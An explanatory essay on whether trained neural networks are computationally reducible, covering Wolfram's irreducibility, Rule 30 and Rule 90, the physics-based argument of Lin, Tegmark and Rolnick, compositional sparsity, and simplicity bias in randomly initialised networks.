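# Are Learned and Engineered Systems Mostly Computationally Reducible?

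## What is computational irreducibility, and why is it a worry about AI?

A step-by-step process is computationally irreducible if no method gives its state after t steps with substantially less work than running all t steps. If such a method exists, the process is reducible and the method is called a shortcut. A shortcut may give only the part of the outcome that one cares about. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position a million years from now about as quickly as its position tomorrow.

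The idea comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the company that makes the mathematical software Mathematica. He and others have applied it to AI. If a capable AI system has to rely on irreducible computation, nobody can predict everything it will do, or give a full account of its behaviour that is much shorter than the computation itself. Others argue that the systems people actually train and build are mostly reducible, because both the world and the training process favour simple functions. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides mean different things by "simple".

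### Wolfram's definition

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram treats the evolution of any system as a computation in which each step takes some effort. He says theoretical science has always relied on much of that effort being unnecessary, because a physicist with the right equation can calculate the outcome without working through every step. Irreducible systems have no such shortcut, and he writes that predicting one takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

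Irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is worthless, so the problem is missing information. Irreducibility would still be a problem for someone who knew the starting state and the rule exactly. A formula for the outcome makes a process reducible only if the formula is easy to evaluate. Wolfram notes that one can always build some formula for the outcome after t steps, if only by nesting the rule inside itself t times.

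Wolfram argues that irreducible processes exist by appealing to universal systems, which can imitate any other computation given the right starting state. If some machine could always reach a universal system's result in fewer steps, it would have to outrun itself, because the universal system can imitate that machine too. The time hierarchy theorem in complexity theory is a precise relative of this argument. It implies, for example, that some functions of an input of length n can be computed in at most about n² log² n steps, but not by any program in n² steps or fewer, up to a constant factor.

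So hard computations exist, but neither argument identifies a particular one. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, concedes that although universality guarantees that suitable starting states exist, it doesn't show how long a given starting state takes to produce a given result.

### The formal version

"Almost as many steps" is too vague to use in a proof, so the physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye tried to make it precise. The definition can't require every predictor to pass through exactly the same states as the system, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct only the last one. That program would avoid the true intermediate states without saving any work, so it wouldn't be a shortcut.

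Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore use a less strict definition. It concerns a function f(n), such as the n-th state of a system, and Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. An enumerating machine for f writes f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the running time of the fastest such machine. Another machine is an *approximation* of an enumerating machine if it writes intermediate results r(1), r(2), ..., and one fixed program can compute each f(i) from r(i). That program's running time must be negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time the fastest enumerating machine takes per value. The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes it is an approximation of this kind. In other words, no machine can compute f(n) without producing intermediate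 results from which the earlier values can be quickly recovered.

It then follows that no speed-up beyond a constant factor is possible. Any machine M that computes an irreducible f leaves, by definition, the trail r(1), r(2), .... Running the helper at each of the n stops adds n times something negligible compared with T(n)/n, so the total extra time is negligible compared with T(n). The combined machine is a full enumerating machine, and no enumerating machine beats T(n) by more than a constant factor, so M does not either.

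Some functions are clearly reducible. A machine can compute 3 to the power 2n by squaring 3 to the power n, which lets it skip most of the earlier powers. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later split the definition in two, because a function can be hard to compute at odd n and equal to 1 at even n. He calls a function strongly irreducible if computing it requires working through the earlier values for every n, and irreducible if this is required for infinitely many n.

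Both definitions depend on the kind of machine. Checking whether a string of length n is a palindrome takes on the order of n² steps on a Turing machine with one tape, which must move back and forth along the string, and on the order of n steps with two tapes. Running one of the cellular automata described below for n steps takes on the order of n³ steps with one tape and n² with two. A claim that a computation cannot be done in fewer than n² steps is therefore meaningful only for a specified machine, although extra tapes can at most reduce the time to its square root.

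Constant factors don't matter, for a related reason. Given a machine that runs in time T(n), one can always build an equivalent machine that runs in time εT(n) + n, with ε as small as one likes. A tenfold speed-up is therefore easy to get, as it is by buying a faster computer, and only the rate at which running time grows with n can distinguish a reducible process from an irreducible one.

The formal definition doesn't apply to a single finite result because, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program for one fixed answer d is always "print d". Anyone who calls an AI system irreducible in the formal sense therefore needs to specify which quantity is growing, such as the length of the input or the number of steps the system runs.

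### Two automata worked by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 (white) or 1 (black). A fixed rule updates the row in steps, setting each cell's new value based on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is numbered by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

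Write p, q and r for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. Rule 90 sets the new value to p + r modulo 2, so a cell turns black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. Rule 30 sets it to p + q + r + qr modulo 2: a cell turns black when its left neighbour differs from "the cell or its right neighbour is black". From one black cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
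|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut that takes only a few lines to derive. Each black cell adds 1 to the cells on its left and right in the next row, with sums taken modulo 2. The cell at position x in row t therefore equals, modulo 2, the number of paths that reach it from the starting cell in t moves, where each move goes one place left or right. A path that ends at x makes k = (t + x)/2 moves to the right, so there are C(t, k) such paths, where C(t, k) is the binomial coefficient. The cell is C(t, k) modulo 2, or 0 when t + x is odd, since no path reaches it. The pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd entries coloured black.

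A theorem of Édouard Lucas implies that the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1, so there is no need to compute the coefficient, which may have hundreds of digits. For example, the cell in row 1,000 that is 40 places to the right of the centre has k = 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Since 1,000 has a 1 in both places where 520 does, the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, whose last digit is a 1 where 1,000 has a 0, so that cell is white. Running the rule to row 1,000 takes about a million cell updates, while the shortcut compares ten pairs of digits. For the whole of row n, which takes order n steps just to write down, Zwirn and Delahaye give order n steps for direct computation and order n² for simulation.

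The path count works because contributions from different cells add. In Rule 30, the product qr prevents this by making one cell's contribution depend on its neighbour. Without that term, Rule 30 would be Rule 150. Wolfram gives another digit formula for Rule 150, in which the n-th cell in the column next to the centre depends only on whether n, in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. Composing Rule 30 with itself repeatedly gives longer and longer expressions, and nobody has found a way to reduce them to a short formula.

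A rule with a product term can still have a shortcut, though. Rule 22, which turns a cell black when exactly one of the cell and its two neighbors is black, also contains products, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a closed form for its growth from a single black cell.

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30 grown from one black cell:

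- Does the column ever become periodic? It does not within the first billion steps.
- Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run? The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones.
- Does computing the n-th cell take at least order n effort?

The last question is about irreducibility, but it sets a lower bar than the definition might suggest. Running the rule takes on the order of n² steps. A method that took on the order of n to the power 1.5 would be a real shortcut, but the answer would still be "yes". Wolfram accepts that regularities in the pattern could bring the number of steps below n², but he suspects that nothing brings it below n. His evidence is a series of failed attempts using statistical tests, searches through large families of simple programs, and neural networks, which did not "get anywhere at all". He also acknowledges that proofs of a minimum number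 of steps are rare, since almost all known lower bounds show only that a program must at least read its input.

As of September 2026, the prize questions appear to be open. Das (2022) claimed in *Rule 30* to have settled the periodicity question, but *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) still lists it as unresolved. That paper rules out a centre column that settles to a constant value, but does not rule out any longer period. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives no lower bound on the computation needed to find a single cell, and remarks that any method below n² would already be of interest.

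One shortcut for Rule 150 is a machine with four internal states that reads the binary digits of n from last to first and gives the answer. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any such machine for the centre column of Rule 30 needs at least 8,191 states. This is the most telling partial result, but it leaves open whether a larger machine of this type or another method would work.

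These verdicts could soon be outdated. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, a Hindustan Times article from November 2026, reports that hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems have been solved with AI since September. For now, Rule 30 is a candidate for irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye also list it as one, alongside the n-th prime number and Rule 110, an automaton known to be universal. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) find that Wolfram takes no position on whether shortcuts are absent or merely unknown. They read his principle as the weaker claim, a statement about our knowledge, which seems safer given the state of the proofs.

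### Three senses of "simple"

Rule 30 is simple in some respects and apparently not in others, so the word needs splitting up.

In one sense, a system is reducible if it has a short description. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Row n of Rule 30 has up to 2n + 1 cells, but a program for it needs only the rule and the number n, which take roughly log₂ n bits plus a constant. For row one million, which has up to about two million cells, that is about 20 bits plus the constant. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long the program runs. Zwirn and Delahaye considered using it to define irreducibility but rejected the definition because an automaton that merely adds a black cell at each end of a black bar would have counted as irreducible.

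"Simple" can also mean having few parameters or low order. A straight line has two parameters and is first order. Rule 30 has three inputs and is second order because its formula includes qr, the product of two inputs. This sense of "simple" is close to having a short description but not the same, because a single parameter can have a million random digits.

Then there is being cheap to predict, which is reducibility. Here is how the senses come apart:

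| | Short description | Few parameters or low order | Cheap to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 from one cell | yes | yes | yes |
| Rule 30 from one cell | yes | yes | no shortcut known |
| A stored list of a million coin tosses | no | no | yes, by looking up the entry |

Wolfram's case centres on the gap between the first column and the last. He suspects that the rules behind complex behaviour are often extremely simple, but holds that working out their consequences can still take irreducible effort.

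### The worry about AI

Wolfram worries that a system cannot both make full use of computation and have behavior that we can guarantee in advance. He reasons that a guarantee requires a shortcut, a way to find out what the system will do without running it through every case. Any system whose behavior can be guaranteed is therefore computationally reducible, but a system limited to reducible computation leaves most of what computers can do unused.

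Neither half of the argument is a theorem about AI. The claim that a guarantee requires a shortcut holds if the guarantee covers everything the system does, but a guarantee about one aspect of its behaviour requires a shortcut only for that aspect. The claim that powerful systems are irreducible rests on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other. The same view leads Wolfram to suspect that the overall behaviour of the human brain is computationally irreducible.

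Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that training a neural network finds "some quite wild computation" that happens to give the right results, rather than building orderly mechanisms. He bases this partly on experiments with very small trained systems. He expects trained networks to contain "pockets" of reducibility, where a local explanation works, but no general explanation of what the whole network does.

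Others have argued for similar limits. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible, there may be no way to understand consciousness, since they take understanding to include being able to anticipate the outcome. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses undecidability to argue that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever harm people. Such a procedure could also be used to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

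Undecidability and irreducibility are easy to confuse. As Wolfram explains, undecidability arises when one asks about the final outcome after perhaps infinitely many steps, whereas irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to get a definite answer about step t. The undecidability result also covers all programs taken together, so engineers can still build one particular program whose behaviour they can prove. This makes the result a weaker reason for concern than the headline conclusion suggests.

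### The reply in four steps

The case that the worry is exaggerated for AI draws on separate bodies of work in physics, learning theory and the engineering of smaller networks. Put together, they make this argument:

1. The functions worth learning are simple, because the laws of physics and the data that nature produces have a great deal of structure.
2. Training finds simple functions, out of the very many that would fit the training data.
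3. Trained networks compress. Engineers can remove much of a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, and lose little performance.
4. Therefore the behaviour of trained networks can be predicted and explained.

Steps 1 to 3 are mostly about short descriptions and few parameters or low order, while step 4 is about prediction that takes little computation. Rule 30 fits in one line and has no known shortcut, so step 4 doesn't follow from simplicity alone. A smaller copy of a network does run faster, but only by a constant factor, which the formal definition ignores. Reaching step 4 requires a further fact about the world or about trained networks that links a short description to a short computation.

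## Do the laws of physics make the functions worth learning simple?

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) make an influential case for the first step of the reply. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, they argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics generates unusually simple data.

A neural network here is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, and each neuron in the layer computes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. Lin and colleagues ask which functions such a network can express and how many neurons it needs. They leave aside how quickly training can find the right weights.

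### The counting puzzle

A Boolean function of n bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ strings and two choices for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. That gives 256 functions for three bits, one for each elementary cellular automaton, and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten bits.

There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits, so describing a network that implements an arbitrary one takes at least 2ⁿ bits. Once n passes 260, that is more bits than the universe has atoms. Photographs have far more than 260 bits. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images, and a program that separates cats from dogs has to give a probability for each of them. Yet networks with a few million parameters do this well.

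Older theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any smooth function, but they allow the layer to be impossibly large, so they don't explain how small networks succeed. The functions people want must therefore belong to a tiny subset that small networks can approximate. This follows from counting alone and is hard to dispute. Lin and colleagues use physics to try to identify the subset.

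### From Bayes' theorem to a Hamiltonian

A classifier has to compute p(y|x), the probability of a label y (such as "cat") given the data x (the pixels). The reverse probability p(x|y), that a cat would give rise to exactly these pixels, is easier to reason about because it follows the direction in which the data arose. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / [sum of p(x|y′) p(y′) over all labels y′]

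Now take negative logarithms, and write H(x, y) = −ln p(x|y) and μ(y) = −ln p(y). The theorem becomes:

p(y|x) = e^−[H(x, y) + μ(y)] / [sum of e^−[H(x, y′) + μ(y′)] over all labels y′]

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. In physics, the Hamiltonian gives a system's energy as a function of its state. Lin and colleagues also use the name for H, the negative logarithm of a probability.

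A softmax, a standard last layer for a classifier, exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by their total. A network that can compute H for every label therefore needs only a softmax on top, with the μ values as biases, to output the label probabilities. If cats and dogs are equally common, and an image has H = 2 for "cat" and H = 3 for "dog", the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The remaining question is whether a small network can compute H.

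### Four neurons that multiply

A polynomial is a sum of products, so a network that can multiply two numbers can build up any polynomial. Multiplication turns out to be cheap. Let σ be the network's nonlinear function, and expand it around zero as a Taylor series:

σ(u) = a + bu + cu² + ...

Here c must not be zero. If it is, a bias can shift the input to a point where the curve bends. Four neurons can then multiply u by v. They compute σ(u + v), σ(−u − v), σ(u − v) and σ(−u + v), and the network adds the first two outputs and subtracts the other two, so the constants cancel. The linear terms and all other odd powers cancel because the inputs come in pairs of opposite sign. The squares leave 2c(u + v)² − 2c(u − v)², which is 8cuv. Dividing by 8c gives uv.

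The remaining error starts at fourth order in u and v, so it shrinks quickly as they get smaller. The network can make them small by multiplying both inputs by a small number λ and the output by 1/λ². With the exponential function as σ, multiplying 2 by 3 this way gives 6.13 for λ = 1/10 and 6.0013 for λ = 1/100.

So a network of fixed size can approximate a given polynomial as closely as one likes if its weights are changed, whereas the older theorems allowed the network to grow without limit as the permitted error shrank. But the weights grow as the error shrinks, and Lin and colleagues accept that practical training can't reach arbitrarily large ones, though scaling by about a tenth is already reasonably good. The result also depends on the choice of σ. One popular choice, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) point out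 in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* that the fixed-size result fails for it, because a network made of straight pieces needs more and more of them to follow a curve more closely.

### Low order, locality and symmetry

Every function of n bits is a polynomial with up to 2ⁿ terms, so being a polynomial is no restriction in itself. For continuous variables, a general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients, or about 4 × 10²² for degree 4 and a million pixels. Lin and colleagues point to three properties common in physics that reduce the number of coefficients.

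One is that the Hamiltonians physicists write down are mostly polynomials of low degree, from 2 to 4. The Hamiltonian of an oscillating spring has degree 2, and that of the standard model of particle physics, the theory of the known particles and most of their forces, has degree 4. Part of the reason is that the first few terms of a Taylor series are enough to describe small disturbances. Another part is that the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), whose negative logarithm is quadratic.

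Locality means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. Most coefficients would link variables that are far apart, and locality makes those zero, so the number of nonzero coefficients grows only in proportion to n. Symmetry then makes many of the remaining coefficients equal. If the same law holds at every place and time, a coefficient needs to be stored only once.

The paper's example is a microphone that measures air pressure at n successive moments. A second of sound at CD quality has 44,100 of these, which gives the following numbers:

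| Assumption added | Parameters | One second of sound |
|---|---|---|
| H has degree 2 | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 972,471,151 |
| Only neighbouring moments interact | 2n | 88,200 |
| The same law holds at every moment | 3 | 3 |

The figure of 2n matches a count of one constant, n linear terms and n − 1 products of neighbours. It leaves out the squares of single pressures, which the top row includes. Including them would change the lower rows to 3n and 4, but the conclusion would be the same.

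Symmetry can also reduce the amount of calculation. A linear operation that treats every position alike ordinarily takes n² multiplications on n numbers, but the fast Fourier transform does it in about n log₂ n. For a million numbers, that is about 20 million multiplications instead of a trillion. This is a shortcut in the full sense and, like the one for Rule 90, it relies on contributions that add. Low order and locality don't guarantee a comparable shortcut.

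### Why depth helps

So far nothing requires more than a few layers. Lin and colleagues base their argument for depth on how data are generated. Complex things usually arise through a sequence of simpler steps, each depending only on the result of the one before, which makes the sequence a Markov chain.

Their main example is the faint radiation left over from the early universe. About ten cosmological parameters determine how strongly the density of matter varied at different scales (about 10⁴ numbers), which in turn determines the pattern of radiation on the sky (10⁸). Radio noise from our galaxy adds to this pattern, producing maps at several frequencies (10⁹), and a satellite records the maps with added receiver noise (10¹²). Cosmologists try to infer the ten parameters from the satellite's record.

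The paper uses sufficient statistics to prove that this inference can proceed one step at a time. A summary of the data is sufficient for an unknown quantity if it keeps all the information the data contain about that quantity, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. In a Markov chain, each level affects the final data only through the next level. All the information the data contain about level i therefore comes through level i + 1, so there is a function that converts the minimal summary for level i + 1 into the one for level i. Applying these functions in turn leads from the data back to the source. The natural network for this inference has a group of layers for each step.

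In the cosmological case, researchers have found efficient and nearly lossless versions of every step, which take from order n to order n³ operations for n input numbers. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the functions exist and puts no limit on how long they take to compute. Multiplying two large primes is a simple step, but undoing it means factoring the product, and much of modern encryption relies on that being slow. The chain may also be very long. Lin and colleagues note that classical physics is always a Markov chain, since the present state fixes what happens next, but concede that this may be an inefficient way to describe the data.

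### Multiplying twenty numbers

Shallow networks can't multiply numbers as efficiently as deep ones. Lin and colleagues prove a "no-flattening theorem", which shows that a network with one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers.

Extending the four-neuron gate to n inputs shows that 2ⁿ neurons are enough. There is one neuron for each way of putting plus or minus signs in front of the inputs, and its output is added if the number of minus signs is even and subtracted if it is odd. Up to degree n, every Taylor series term that lacks at least one input appears in pairs with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the product of all n inputs.

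The proof that the network needs at least 2ⁿ hidden neurons starts by differentiating its output with respect to every subset of the inputs. If the network computes the product of its inputs, each of these 2ⁿ derivatives is the product of the remaining inputs, and no such product is a weighted sum of the others. But all the derivatives depend on the same hidden neurons, so with fewer than 2ⁿ neurons, some of the products would have to be weighted sums of others, which is a contradiction.

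Multiplying 20 numbers with one hidden layer therefore takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 neurons. A deep network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 19 multiplications at four neurons each, or 76 neurons in five layers, plus a few to carry a leftover number to the next layer.

The theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer, and it requires the network's Taylor series to match the product, which is stricter than requiring a small error. Rolnick and Tegmark dropped the Taylor series requirement and extended the result to sparse polynomials, which have few terms. The restriction to few terms matters because most polynomials of high degree in many variables need exponentially many neurons at any depth. Rolnick and Tegmark also found a construction with k hidden layers in which the number of neurons grows exponentially in the k-th root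 of n, instead of in n itself. With two hidden layers, it can multiply 20 numbers using 112 neurons: 16 for each of five groups of four numbers, and 32 to multiply the five results.

If anything, the no-flattening theorem supports the case for irreducibility, because it proves that collapsing a multi-step process into one step can require prohibitively more computation. Lin and colleagues say deep networks succeed because the world works in steps, and imitating those steps takes less computation than skipping them.

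### Where the physics argument weakens

Lin and colleagues claim only that low-order Hamiltonians turn up more often than they would if all polynomials were equally likely. They acknowledge that even a very simple Hamiltonian can produce complicated data. One example is the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which each atom's spin points up or down and interacts with its neighbours. If one discards some of the spins, the distribution of the rest will generally be complicated. If one observes some arbitrary function of the spins instead, the result "will generally be a mess", and locality may disappear too.

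These concessions weaken the argument considerably, because most data of interest are what remains after some variables have been discarded and the rest transformed. A photograph of a cat omits depth, the far side of the cat, and the molecular detail. This problem is easy to miss because "Hamiltonian" can mean either a system's energy or the negative logarithm of a probability. The two agree for a system in thermal equilibrium, apart from a constant and a choice of units. A cat photograph isn't a system in equilibrium, so the degree of the standard model's energy function, which is 4, doesn't tell us the degree of H for cat photographs.

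Text, drawings and music are even further from particle physics. Lin and colleagues expect the Hamiltonians for these to be more complex than those of simple physical systems, but much closer to those of natural data than to random functions. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it, and text is the case that matters most for language models.

They also exclude cryptography, which aims to produce patterns that look random. I think that this exclusion reveals a gap in the reasoning.

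According to the paper, data are manageable because each step that generates them has few parameters. A cipher also consists of a few simple steps, and its program fits on a few pages, but its output is hard to learn. A generating process with few parameters therefore can't be enough to make data learnable.

The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world explain why networks succeed, but they doubt that Lin and colleagues have found the right facts. They see no clear reason to think that the functions inside trained networks are simple. Even if physicists mostly care about simple Hamiltonians, they argue, the connection between those Hamiltonians and recognising dogs would still need to be explained.

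In the 1990s Ruderman and Bialek photographed woodland in a New Jersey park and found that the pictures have the same statistics at every scale. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32 left the distribution of contrast unchanged. The distribution also has fatter tails than a Gaussian, so the argument that many small influences lead to a quadratic H doesn't hold for these images.

Batterman and Woodward suggest that networks tell classes apart using correlations among three or more pixels. With a collaborator, they calculated how often two pixels a given distance apart are both white in images of handwritten digits, then did the same for three. The plots for three pixels distinguish the digits better. This is a comparison by eye on one easy dataset, and it shows only that the information is available to a network.

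High-order correlations don't rule out a simple Hamiltonian, though. The Ising model's Hamiltonian contains only single spins and products of neighbouring pairs, yet groups of four spins are correlated in ways that no Gaussian can reproduce. Calculating those correlations from the Hamiltonian is the complicated part. So the criticism is compatible with a short description, but it counts against the idea that a short description makes the network's task easy.

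Batterman and Woodward's most practical evidence concerns tables, such as spreadsheets of customer records, where neighbouring entries needn't resemble each other. Neural networks did worse on these than methods based on decision trees. This gap is what one would expect if success depends on a match between the network and its data, though the comparisons they cite date from 2022 and the gap may have changed since. They conclude that calling a function "simple" explains little until someone identifies the features of the data that the function fits.

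### The dispute over renormalisation

Physicists have a well-tested way of reducing complicated detail to a few parameters. Coarse-graining describes a system by fewer, larger-scale variables and discards the detail. Renormalisation repeats this and tracks how the parameters of the Hamiltonian change at each step.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of images. Its Hamiltonian has a parameter y₀ for brightness squared, y₁ for the square of the brightness gradient, and y₂, y₃ and so on for higher derivatives. Replacing each block of b by b pixels with a suitably scaled average multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With two-by-two blocks, y₀ grows fourfold, y₁ stays the same, y₂ falls to a quarter and y₃ to a sixteenth. After five rounds, y₂ has fallen to about a thousandth and y₃ to about a millionth, so a network that needs only the large-scale features can ignore them. The model shows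 how a long list of parameters can shrink to two, although it is quadratic and therefore Gaussian, which real photographs are not.

The dispute is about how closely deep learning resembles this procedure. In 2014 Mehta and Schwab proposed an exact mapping between one form of renormalisation and deep belief networks, which learn the distribution of their data without labels. An early version of the paper by Lin and Tegmark claimed to refute the mapping with a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta (2016) pointed out in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* that the counterexample preserves only the free energy, a single number that summarises the whole system. Their mapping also requires the sum of e^T(v, h) over all h to equal 1 for every v, where T(v, h) is the coupling between the original variables v and the coarse-grained variables h. This condition, which the counterexample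 violates, ensures that adding h leaves the distribution of v unchanged. They also acknowledged that a typing error in their own paper may have caused the misunderstanding.

Schwab and Mehta seem to be right about this, and the 2017 version omits the counterexample, though it still argues that renormalisation makes sense only once someone has decided which features to keep. To predict whether a liquid will burn Alice's finger, one needs its temperature but not the positions of its roughly 10²³ particles, and a different question would need different variables. Schwab and Mehta's comment doesn't address the paper's other claims. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group* (2023) later trained simple networks on the Ising model and found that their layers group spins into blocks much as renormalisation does, but that their weights don't agree with it quantitatively,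 so the resemblance is suggestive but not yet an explanation.

### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his colleagues at MIT have developed a more general account that doesn't rely on physics. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions, each with at most a small constant number of inputs, and the number of these functions grows at most polynomially in d. The product of 20 numbers is an example, because it can be computed with 19 functions that each multiply two inputs.

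For such functions, a deep network that follows the same structure needs on the order of d/ε² parameters to achieve an error of ε, where d is the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of 1/ε^d. With 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the deep network needs 2,000 parameters, while the network with one hidden layer may need 10²⁰.

Poggio (2025) claims in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. The proof uses a textbook construction. Poggio fixes the number of input and output bits and writes out a copy of the machine's tape for each time step. In each step the machine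 reads and changes only the cell under its head, so a small circuit with a few inputs can compute each cell from the previous copy. Replacing every logic gate with a few neurons then gives a deep network in which each part has at most three inputs and whose total size is polynomial in the machine's running time.

This network has one or more layers for every step the machine took, so it repeats the computation without saving any steps. The theorem therefore applies to any process that runs in polynomial time, whether or not it has a shortcut.

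If all efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse, then ciphers are too, so sparsity can't explain why networks learn some functions and not others. Danhofer and colleagues accept this. They cite Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, who showed in 1986 that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient method can learn, from examples of inputs and outputs alone, every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes.

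Learning is also easier when the complicated parts of a function build on simpler parts that training can find first, or when the data show the intermediate steps, as written reasoning often does. Danhofer and colleagues list two open questions: which structures training can discover unaided, and which decomposition a network learns when a function has several. They also discuss rival explanations, such as the idea that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input.

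The argument from physics shows that, where its assumptions hold, a network can represent the functions people care about with few parameters. But the number of parameters doesn't limit the time needed to work out their consequences. In one of Lin and colleagues' own examples, the 32 parameters of the standard model define the probability of every possible megapixel image of a galaxy, because they specify the process that turned primordial hydrogen into galaxies. Calculating such a probability directly from the 32 numbers would require following the gas through billions of years of collapse and collision, and none of the paper's theorems bounds the computation this would take. Even Rule 30 would pass the tests in the microphone example, since it is second order, local and the same at every cell.

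## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

A network that can represent a simple function can also represent a vast number of complicated ones that fit the same training data. The second step of the reply to Wolfram is the claim that training settles on the simple ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

Networks don't have to find simple functions. In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, which left no pattern to learn. Image-recognition networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly. Given the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also classified new images well. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this experiment to ask why a network that can memorise anything would generalise, that is, give correct answers for inputs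 outside its training data. A bias towards simple functions would explain this if the true function is also simple.

### Drawing weights at random

A network's parameters determine which function it computes, and many settings of the parameters give the same function. The parameter–function map assigns each setting to its function. If some functions have far more settings than others, randomly drawn parameters will mostly give those functions, before any training.

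The smallest interesting case is one neuron with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can be worked out by hand. The neuron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The weights, w₁ and w₂, are both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Weights | Probability | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 1/4 | 0000 |
| Both positive | 1/4 | 0111 |
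| Only w₁ positive, sum positive | 1/8 | 0011 |
| Only w₁ positive, sum negative | 1/8 | 0010 |
| Only w₂ positive, sum positive | 1/8 | 0101 |
| Only w₂ positive, sum negative | 1/8 | 0100 |

There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits, so choosing one uniformly at random would give each a probability of 1/16. The neuron instead produces the function that always outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and it can't produce ten of the functions at all. Its four outputs are equally likely to contain zero, one, two or three 1s.

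A group at Oxford has studied this map in much larger networks. The most complete report of this work is *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement cites an earlier proof that the pattern in the table holds for a single neuron with any number of inputs. With seven inputs, a random neuron outputs 0 for every input about once in 128 draws, compared with once in 2¹²⁸ draws for a function chosen uniformly at random from all functions on seven bits.

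### The seven-bit experiment

The main experiment uses networks with seven binary inputs, one binary output and ten layers of 40 neurons. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so a string of 128 bits can record a network's output for every input. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the networks are large enough to produce any of them. The researchers drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions.

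They also needed to measure how complex each function is. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used a stand-in based on the Lempel–Ziv method, which is related to the methods that compress computer files. It reads a string from left to right and counts the stretches that it can't copy from earlier in the string. A string that repeats 01 has a low score, and a record of coin tosses has a high one.

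The probability P(f) of drawing a function f fell exponentially with its complexity K(f), in line with this bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the complexity measure and the kind of network, but not on the function. Because this is an upper bound, complex functions must be rare, but simple ones need not be common.

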